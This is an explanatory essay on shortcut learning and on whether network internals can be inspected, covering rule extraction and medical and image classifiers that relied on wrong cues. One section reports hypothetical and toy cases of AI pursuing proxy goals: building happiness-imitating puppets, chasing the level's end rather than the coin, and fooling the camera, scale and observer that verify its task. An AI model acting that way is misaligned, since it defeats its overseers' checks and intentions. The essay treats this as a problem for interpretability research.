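# Can deep networks be made transparent enough to check that they learned the intended concept?

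## What it means to check that a network learned the intended concept

An artificial neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. To make one that sorts photographs, a programmer supplies thousands of sorted photographs instead of writing rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the examples. Because no person chose these numbers, no one can tell what the network responds to just by reading them. A network that answers every test question correctly may be responding to something its designers never had in mind. Researchers in interpretability study what happens inside trained networks to try to find out what they respond to.

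### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function (a common one replaces negative totals with zero). The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel, each later layer receives the activations of the one before, and the last produces the output, such as a score for "tank". A layer of 500 neurons therefore turns each photograph into a list of 500 numbers, called a vector. A deep network is one with many layers. Even a network with two layers can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, given enough neurons, as Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*. The general design therefore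 rules out very few functions, and the function a network computes depends almost entirely on its weights.

To train a network, its designers collect examples labeled with the right answers and choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the labels. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss depends only on outputs and labels, matching a label lowers it no matter what computation produced the match. Even perfect training would not change this, since, as Freiesleben points out, the loss determines a best answer only for inputs that can occur in the data. On any other input the network extrapolates, and the loss does not determine how.

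### A thousand photographs

Suppose an army wants a network that detects tanks at the edge of a wood. A photographer takes 500 pictures of the wood with tanks on a cloudy day and 500 without tanks on a sunny day. The engineers train the network on 800 pictures chosen at random and test it on the other 200. This held-out test is standard practice, and it would reveal a network that had only memorised the 800 training answers, because that network would do no better than chance on the rest. It would not reveal a network that detects clouds instead of tanks. Tanks and clouds always appear together in these pictures, so a network that detects either one scores 200 out of 200. Adding a million more pictures from the same two days would not help the engineers tell which one the network had learned to detect.

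Two yes-or-no properties, tank and cloud, allow four kinds of photograph, and the shoot contains two of them. The labels fix the answer for those two kinds and leave the other two open, so four different rules fit the data perfectly. Suppose the photographer now goes back for 100 tanks in sun and 100 empty woods under cloud:

| The network says "tank" when it finds | Training pictures right (of 800) | Held-out pictures right (of 200) | Tanks in sun right (of 100) | Empty woods under cloud right (of 100) |
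|---|---|---|---|---|
| a tank | 800 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| cloud | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| a tank and cloud together | 800 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| a tank or cloud or both | 800 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

The rules differ only in the last two columns. If a third property also tracked the other two, such as a different camera on each day, there would be eight kinds of photograph, six of them missing from the data, and 2⁶ = 64 rules would fit. With ten properties in total, 2¹⁰²² rules would fit. A perfect score excludes none of them, though most are absurd and no training run would ever learn them.

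An irrelevant cue can cause trouble even if it doesn't match the intended property perfectly. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow written instructions, gives a general condition. If T is the intended property and Z is the irrelevant cue, a shortcut becomes possible when their mutual information I(T;Z), the amount that knowing one reveals about the other, is above zero in the training data. In the tank shoot, it is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no property. If 5 in every 100 pictures broke the pattern, split evenly between those with and without tanks, the mutual information would fall to about 0.71 bits, but the cloud rule would still classify 95 percent of the pictures correctly.

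When several rules fit the labels, something else determines which one a network learns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in images where stars always stood at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned position, and its accuracy fell to guessing once the shapes moved. They call such a rule a shortcut. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have relied on position, they note, so here the architecture determined which rule the network learned. From here on, the intended concept is the property the designers want the output to depend on, and a shortcut is a different property that is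 correlated with it in the training data and that the network uses instead or as well.

Training data and architecture together do not determine which rule a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed that sets such things as the starting weights. On held-out pictures, the 50 networks averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a point. On coarsely pixelated copies of such pictures, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Similar scores on the ordinary test therefore did not show that the networks had learned the same rule.

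The tank scenario is easy to reproduce in the laboratory. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify four shapes drawn in four textures, with texture closely correlated with shape in the training images. One small network classified every test image correctly when the correlation held. When shape and texture conflicted, it classified only 3.8 percent of the images correctly, and on 94 percent it chose the shape associated with the texture.

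### Did the tank story happen?

The example above is a tidied version of the best-known anecdote in the field. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) sets it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's networks. The army trains a net on pictures of woods with and without tanks, and the net does well on pictures it has never seen. The researchers take more photographs in the same woods to make sure, and the net fails completely. Someone then notices that the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) repeats the story with the weather reversed. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues), the task is to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The paper credits this version to the Dreyfus article, which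 does not contain it.

The tank story is probably untrue. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call it a "legend" and cite no source, though Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Hubert Dreyfus left that word out when he retold the story in a book published the same year as their account. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ on the decade, the country, the number of photographs and the cue the network learned, and none can be traced to an original report. The most likely source is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled in 2013 that some fifty years earlier, after a talk on a tank-detecting network, he had suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked. Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall published work on detecting tanks in aerial photographs in 1964, but a related study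 from the same project describes a processing step that removes overall brightness, so their system may have been unable to make this mistake.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern network would be unlikely to rely on brightness either, because engineers now routinely standardise it, train on artificially lightened and darkened copies, and start from networks that already detect edges and shapes. That seems right about brightness, but such precautions only protect against nuisances that engineers know about. Real classifiers have picked up wrong cues, including an insect recogniser that relied on bubbles in the preserving alcohol.

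The comment around the story is the part of the 1992 article that has aged best. Dreyfus and Dreyfus write that when a net groups new cases in an unexpected way, one could say that it failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it had been using a different definition of the category all along. On the second description, the net has not malfunctioned, so there is no error to find in the training records.

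### Happy people and imitations of them

Soares retells the story because he thinks the same mistake could occur in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their operators intend. He imagines a system that rates possible outcomes and acts to bring about the one it rates highest. Its designers train the ratings on real examples, with happy human beings labelled high and pointless suffering labelled low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable. Animatronic puppets that imitate happiness satisfy that rule, so the system might build them. Soares classes this problem under "unforeseen inductions". The designers could have prevented it with a few examples of puppets labelled low, but he finds it entirely plausible that nobody would think to include them, because the point is too obvious to humans to need stating.

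An acting system is also worse placed than a tank classifier, which waits for whatever photographs arrive. A system that searches for highly rated outcomes will tend to move towards exactly those cases where the learned rule and the intended one come apart, because cheap imitations can score higher than anything real. Soares would like the system to notice when its examples leave a question open and to ask. He admits this is hard to get right: it might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about elevation, and only get round to whether brains matter long after the programmers had lost interest. (He treats separately what happens when the system revises its own picture of the world, with a machine trained to make diamond as the example.)

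The puppets are a thought experiment, but a milder case has occurred in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran and dodged obstacles skilfully, but it headed for the end of the level instead of the coin. The reward had been correct throughout. The example shows that an agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, though a toy game is no evidence of how often powerful systems would fail this way.

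### Why more testing runs out

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, in which a tester observes a network's outputs on specially designed inputs. The tester can score subgroups separately, change the conditions under which the data arise, or alter one feature of an input and see whether the output changes. These tests are worth doing, but someone must first name the property to test. For example, photos of tanks on sunny days can reveal that a tank detector relies on clouds, but they won't reveal that it relies on differences between cameras if the photographer still uses one camera for tanks and another for empty woods.

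Data from a new place can expose a shortcut that no one has thought of, provided the new place differs in the relevant respect. In the legend, nobody suspected the weather, but a new batch of photographs happened to break the pattern. Collecting more data cannot help with situations that do not exist yet, such as Soares's puppets. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that must put a sandwich in a room, with a camera, a scale and a human observer to confirm success. Nothing in its training examples separates a sandwich from an object that fools all three. Taylor and colleagues doubt that increasingly elaborate sensors would keep up with a highly capable system.

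They suggest that overseers would do better if they could evaluate a system's internal reasons for a decision as well as the decision itself. In the tank case, an engineer who could see that the output depended on the brightness of the sky would know that the network had learned to detect cloudy weather instead of tanks, even without a photograph of a tank in sunshine to test it on.

### Presence, use and exclusion

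Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating it must eliminate or change the concept's role in the output. A part that represents addition, for example, would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network could no longer do sums it used to get right. These conditions correspond closely to the two claims that any full check must support, that the network encodes the intended concept (presence) and that its output depends on that concept (use).

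Presence and use can both hold in a network that nobody should trust. A network that follows the third rule in the table, "a tank and cloud together", detects tanks, and its answers would change if someone deleted its tank detector, so both claims hold. But it misses every tank in sunshine. Trusting a network requires a third claim, exclusion, which is that nothing unintended also drives the output, even on new kinds of input. Exclusion is by far the hardest of the three to support. For presence and use, an investigator needs to find one thing and study it, while exclusion concerns everything else in the network and inputs that no one has yet seen. It also requires a decision about what counts as unintended, which Geirhos and colleagues say is in the eye of the beholder. Tyre tracks leading into the wood might be fair evidence of a tank or a shortcut, depending on what the army wants.

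Researchers have two basic instruments for these claims, and they need some way of telling whether the instruments work.

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a network's activations. If it succeeds, that is evidence that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses it. The probe can also learn a shortcut. In an example from Freiesleben, a probe meant to detect basketballs may have learned to detect orange instead, if basketballs are the only orange objects in its training set.

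In an intervention, researchers change part of a network's internal activity, or delete it (ablation), to see whether the output changes. A change is evidence that the network uses a particular concept, provided the researchers are right that the altered part encodes that concept.

Ground truth is independent knowledge of what a network learned, which researchers can use to score an inspection method. They usually obtain it by planting a cue in the training data, but they must then check that the network learned to use the cue. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026), classifiers came to rely on a planted background sound for four of the five kinds of target sound. Classifiers trained on the fifth kind, barking dogs with a ticking clock in the background, showed no sign of using the clock.

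## Rules extracted from the small networks of the 1990s

If someone could translate a network into a short list of rules that gives the network's answer on every possible input, reading the list would settle presence, use and exclusion together. A property that appears nowhere in the rules could not affect the output. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method for extracting such rules to 1988 and count 81 methods in 89 papers, many from the 1990s. The networks of that decade were small, and their inputs usually had names, such as a patient's cholesterol level or the letter at a given place in a DNA sequence, so a doctor or a biologist could judge whether a rule made sense. A 1990s study of pneumonia patients showed that one readable rule can be enough to expose a wrong cue.

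*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies the methods by how much of the network's interior they use. Decompositional methods derive a rule for each neuron from its weights, then chain these rules together. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs for chosen inputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches.

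### Reading the weights: M-of-N

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) built neural networks from existing rules. One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that switch on a gene. They started with 14 rules from the biological literature, which on their own recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. They gave the network heavy weights where the rules specified a connection and light weights elsewhere, trained it on examples, and then tried to turn the trained network back into rules.

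To do this, they treat each unit as a switch that is on when the total weight of its active inputs exceeds a threshold. Searching for every combination of inputs that turns the unit on is the obvious method, but a unit with 20 inputs has over a million combinations. The M-of-N method avoids most of this search by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 11 (a bias of −11 in another common notation) and seven inputs, of which three (A, B and C) have weights near 6 and four have weights near 1.

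1. The algorithm groups connections with similar weights, here into a heavy group of three and a light group of four.
2. It gives every connection its group's average weight, say 6.1 and 1.1.
3. It deletes groups that cannot affect the result. One heavy input plus all four light ones makes 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is too little, while two heavy inputs make 12.2 without any help. The light group never decides anything, so it goes.
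4. It retrains the thresholds, with the weights held fixed, to repair any damage. This unit needs no repair.
5. It writes the unit as a weighted rule: on if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, B and C exceeds 11.
6. It simplifies the rule to "at least 2 of A, B and C".

The exhaustive search would have produced three separate rules for the same unit (A and B, A and C, B and C).

Step 3 also has a less careful part. The algorithm runs every training example through the network and sets each group's contribution to zero in turn, a form of ablation. If this never changes whether the unit is on, the algorithm deletes the group. If the threshold in the example were 10 instead of 11, one heavy input and all four light ones would be enough to turn the unit on. If each condition held independently in a quarter of inputs, as it would for letters in random DNA, that combination would occur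 about once in 600 inputs. A hundred training examples would probably not include it, so the algorithm would delete the light group and produce the same 2-of-3 rule. The rule would match the unit on more than 99.8 percent of inputs and fail only on those where the four light inputs determine whether the unit turns on.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters and on splice junctions, the boundaries at which cells cut surplus material out of a gene's message. They measured fidelity, which is how often the extracted rules give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. On the training examples, the M-of-N rules had a fidelity of 99 percent for promoters and 93 percent for splice junctions, compared with 87 and 86 percent for a version of the search method. The M-of-N method reduced a promoter network with 3,000 connections to nine rules, while the search produced an average of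 322 rules with 1,582 conditions between them. On new examples, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks.

Four of the original 14 rules concerned the twist of the DNA helix, but none of these were among the nine extracted rules, because the network had learned to ignore the twist. Other learning programs given the same rules also dropped it or seldom used it, so Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence about the biology and not as an artefact of their method. The result is encouraging for checking what a network has learned, because extraction revealed that the network did not use a concept its designers had built in.

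The rules were much less faithful where the network was wrong. On training examples that the network misclassified, they gave the network's answer only 31 percent of the time for splice junctions and 10 percent for promoters. These percentages rest on few cases, because networks make few mistakes on their training examples, but the rules also differed from the network where it was wrong in an experiment on the MONKS problems. These are puzzles about 432 imaginary figures, described by features such as head shape and jacket colour, that follow a rule the experimenters know. In all but one of the variants that the networks could learn, the extracted rules classified every figure correctly after fewer training examples than the network needed. The networks had fitted their training examples perfectly, but spurious correlations among lightly weighted connections caused errors on other figures,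 and extraction deleted those connections.

The extracted rules describe a better classifier than the network that will make the decisions. Towell and Shavlik count this as an advantage, and it is one for someone who wants good rules, but it is a serious problem for someone checking the network.

### Querying the network: TREPAN

M-of-N only works on networks built from rules, and it assumes that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged. Craven and Shavlik dropped both requirements in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their algorithm, TREPAN, does not use the network's weights. It uses the network as an oracle that can classify any input, and grows a decision tree (a branching series of questions that ends in a classification) to imitate it.

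TREPAN first uses the network to classify the training examples, ignoring their true labels. It then looks for the question that best separates the network's classifications, often an M-of-N question such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?" Ordinary tree-growing programs have few examples left to work with lower in the tree. TREPAN avoids this by generating more. It draws a value for each feature according to how common that value is in the training data, makes sure the new example fits the answers that lead to that point in the tree, and has the network classify it. In the original tests, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question.

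To decide where to add the next question, the algorithm scores each unfinished point n in the tree:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at that point, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A point that 20 percent of inputs reach, with 90 percent agreement, scores 0.02, so it is expanded before a point that 1 percent reach, with 50 percent agreement, which scores 0.005. Growth stops when the remaining points are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit, here 15 questions, so the tree may never be expanded in a rare region that it describes badly.

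Craven and Shavlik compared the trees with their networks, and with trees that a standard program called C4.5 learned directly from the data, on examples that none of them had trained on:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
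| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

On the protein-coding problem, C4.5's tree used 155 questions and was slightly less accurate than TREPAN's, which used ten. In every row, imitating a network produced a more accurate tree than learning from the data alone, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant.

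The promoter trees matched the correct answers more often than they matched the network. Because there are only two possible answers, the error and disagreement rates are enough to calculate how many of the network's mistakes the tree shared. The network was wrong on 9.4 percent of examples, the tree on 12.4 percent, and they disagreed on 14.3 percent, so both were wrong on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75 percent. The tree therefore reproduced only about 40 percent of the network's mistakes. A person reading it would get a poor idea of how the network fails, though a fair idea of how it succeeds. For the voting data, the same calculation shows that the tree reproduced about 83 percent of the network's mistakes.

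Larger trees and more queries improved fidelity. In his thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) allowed up to 31 questions per tree and reported fidelity between 89.1 and 96.8 percent on six problems, with promoters still the lowest. He also tried TREPAN on two networks that other researchers had built without planning to extract rules from them. One controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree of only four questions chose the same action as the network about 90 percent of the time, including in kinds of traffic absent from the data used to grow the tree. Most disagreements arose where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally.

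The other network predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. It was right on 61.6 percent of test days and the tree on 60.6 percent, but the two agreed on only about 80 percent of days, and adding more questions to the tree barely helped. Craven explains that the network often predicted almost no change, and that the tree had trouble matching its small swings between up and down. In simulated trading the two earned similar profits. Some disagreements are therefore harmless, but the fidelity score counts trivial and serious ones equally.

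### What fidelity leaves out

The taxonomy of Andrews and colleagues includes four measures of rule quality. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues define them, accuracy is agreement with the true answers, fidelity is agreement with the network, consistency is whether separate training runs lead to rules that make the same predictions, and comprehensibility is usually measured by the number and length of the rules. Fidelity matters most for checking a network, because even accurate rules are no use if they don't describe the network. But fidelity is averaged over a set of inputs, so how informative it is depends on which inputs are in the set.

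In the tank example, suppose the network detects clouds and someone describes it with the rule "it answers 'tank' when there is a tank". The rule agrees with the network on all 1,000 original photographs, so its fidelity is 100 percent even though it is false. Measuring fidelity on held-out photographs from the same shoot has the same weakness as measuring accuracy on them.

TREPAN's invented inputs could expose the error if "tank" and "cloud" were two named features. Because TREPAN draws features separately, some of its queries would describe a tank under a clear sky, and the network would output "no tank". This only helps when separately drawn features make sensible inputs, and drawing a photograph's pixels separately produces visual noise. Even with named features, queries that could reveal a shortcut can lower the fidelity score. On a telephone data set whose features depended strongly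 on one another, Craven found that trees grown without invented inputs matched the network considerably better on ordinary test examples, because the misleading queries had drawn TREPAN away from fitting inputs that really occur.

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* takes a different approach, called validity interval analysis. It starts from the range of inputs that a proposed rule covers and works out the possible range of activations in each layer. If those ranges exclude every output except the one in the rule, the rule holds for all the inputs it covers, including untested ones, which is the kind of evidence that exclusion requires. But Craven and Shavlik point out that while Thrun could verify a rule, he had no search procedure for finding a concise set of rules.

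Conciseness conflicts with fidelity almost everywhere in this literature. On NETtalk, a task of turning English spelling into pronunciation, Craven found that fidelity kept rising as the trees grew. The number of questions in a tree can also understate its complexity. His promoter trees averaged fewer than 12 questions, but those questions contained about 105 references to features. An earlier method by Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs, enough, as Towell and Shavlik put it, to "drown researchers in a sea of rules". Pruning makes such a list readable, but a shortcut is most likely to show up in rare events, and *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) warns that rules simplified by discarding outliers may respond wrongly to those events.

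Rules that cover only one input and its neighbourhood are more faithful to the network than rules for all inputs, according to *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018). But they do not describe what the network does on other inputs, so they cannot rule out that it learned an unintended concept.

### As networks grew

Interest in rule extraction faded after the 1990s, which El Mekkaoui and colleagues tentatively attribute to a general loss of interest in neural networks. When networks became popular again, they were much deeper, but most of the methods in the review suit networks with at most three hidden layers (the layers between input and output). *NN2Rules* (2022) describes existing weight-reading methods as limited to a single hidden layer of one older type of unit. This slightly overstates the limitation, since DeepRED and a few successors handle several layers, but running times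 that grow exponentially with depth have been a problem for these methods.

Apart from the problem of speed, weight-reading methods assume that each unit stands for something a person could name. El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that networks learn distributed representations, in which many units together encode one concept and each unit contributes to many concepts. If so, rules written unit by unit don't correspond to concepts, even when they describe each unit accurately. The change in inputs also makes rules harder to check. A biologist can assess a rule about the letter at position −35, but hardly anyone could assess a rule about the brightness of 400 separate pixels.

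Perfect fidelity is possible in principle, since *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) presents an algorithm that converts a network exactly into a decision tree. But the tree retains the network's complexity. If each unit can be on or off, 30 units allow more than a billion patterns, and even if most never occur, the rest can be far too many to read. Proofs that some forms of rule extraction are computationally hard suggest that better programming will not always solve this problem.

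El Mekkaoui and colleagues report renewed interest in rule extraction in recent years. They consider query-based imitation the most suitable approach for deep networks because it does not depend on their design, but add that an imitation is an approximation and may not describe the network completely or accurately. Research on large language models in 2025 and 2026 still uses readable stand-ins, mainly sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activations instead of replacing the whole model with rules.

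## Reports of working classifiers that had learned the wrong cue

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

In the mid-1990s, a research project in Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely recover at home, which would save the cost of a hospital stay. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals, with 46 facts about each, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. One method was a neural network with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Another learned if-then rules directly from the patient records, whereas M-of-N and TREPAN extract rules from a trained network.

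Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious danger for these patients but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This early, intensive treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that lowered their risk.

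This pattern would have held up on new data, unlike the clouds in the tank story, because asthma would go along with survival in any hospital that rushed asthmatics into intensive care. The fault was in the labels, which recorded whether patients survived with hospital treatment, when the intended concept was their risk without it. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had already described the general problem in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), a paper about the rule-learning program. Because all their patients were inpatients, they had to assume that people at low risk in hospital would not be at higher risk at home. They did not name asthmatics as an exception. Caruana points out that whether the pattern is an error depends on the purpose. An insurer predicting how many patients will die should use it.

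The team decided against using the network on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics, but worried about what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate them as low-risk too. The team preferred logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but that mistake was in a single weight that anyone could change.

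How much accuracy they gave up depends on the data set. Caruana and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of pneumonia patients, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients described above, the network scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression, and Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other.

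Nobody established that the network had learned the asthma rule. The inference is strong, since several other methods learned the rule from the same kind of records, but in 2017 Caruana was still only "pretty sure". Cooper and colleagues had described trained networks as difficult to inspect. But because asthma was a named input, researchers could easily have tested the network by giving it the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the predicted risks. That would have settled whether the network used this one cue, but someone first had to suspect asthma, and that suspicion came from the readable rule.

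The rules also missed other misleading patterns. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the same patients, which graphs how each fact about a patient raises or lowers the predicted risk. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843) and showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana's later account adds heart disease. He believes the old network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, but the rule learner had produced no rules about either. The team could have deleted the asthma rule, found nothing else alarming in the list, and still been wrong to trust the network.

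### A tag on photographs of horses

In the pneumonia project, researchers found the problem using a second model. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a problem by examining the classifier itself. Using PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, they compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches and passes the summary to a simple classifier. Both recognised horses very well on the usual test.

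To see what the classifiers relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through the computation, dividing up the output score at each step until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. Plotting the shares gives a heat map, a picture marking the parts of an input that, according to the method, mattered most to the output. The deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Hardly anyone looks through all the pictures in such a collection, and the tag had gone unnoticed for years.

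Experiments with planted cues have shown that heat maps can mislead, so the follow-up test matters more than the heat map. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's horse score fell sharply, while the deep network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier switched from "car" to "horse".

The deep network had learned a different shortcut, using the padding at the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had added the padding because the network needed square images, and around aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed the problem when they examined heat maps for all 20 kinds of object by eye. They found it with a program that groups similar heat maps within each class and flags classes whose groups are sharply distinct. Changing the padding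 then strongly affected the network's output. The same program sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heat maps for horses into four groups, one each for horses with riders, for hurdles and other riding equipment, for the tag in upright photographs, and for the tag in wide photographs.

Deep networks can also learn the horse tag. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a network trained to distinguish PASCAL horse images from a large collection of ordinary images. The network's heat maps highlighted the tag, and it also gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

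### X-rays that identify the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 percent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 percent at the NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. A deep network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

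The 0.931 on the combined images was a little odd, because the network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. AUC measures how often the network ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. The published rates imply that in nearly three quarters of these pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so anything that identifies the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

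The researchers then trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions, on average, were each enough to identify the source.

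This shows that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it. For that, the researchers changed the training data. They put together five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with pneumonia in 5 percent overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
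|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital carried no information about pneumonia, the network did about equally well on images from the training hospitals and from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the training hospitals. Every network trained with pneumonia split unevenly between hospitals did worse on the Indiana images than the one trained with an even split. This pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used the hospital as a cue, and the researchers established it without examining any network's activations.

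The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The original network, trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images, did better in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital's images alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725. A drop in score at a new hospital shows that the original figure was inflated, but this network had probably still learned something about pneumonia in addition to the shortcut.

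### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease using X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Every difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, just as the weather matched the presence of tanks. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they learn. They had to build their own because the teams had published instructions for making their models but not the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The results therefore apply to this type of model, not to any particular published one.

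DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two data sets and tested them on both. In the first set, the infected patients' X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the uninfected patients' came from the NIH. In the second, both kinds came from the region of Valencia in Spain, and the researchers had expected this set to contain fewer shortcuts. The networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from the set they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70, respectively, on the other set.

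Two results made explanations other than a shortcut less likely. Simpler models lost as much accuracy, so the networks' complexity was probably not the cause. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, which suggests it did not arise because the infected patients in the papers were more visibly ill.

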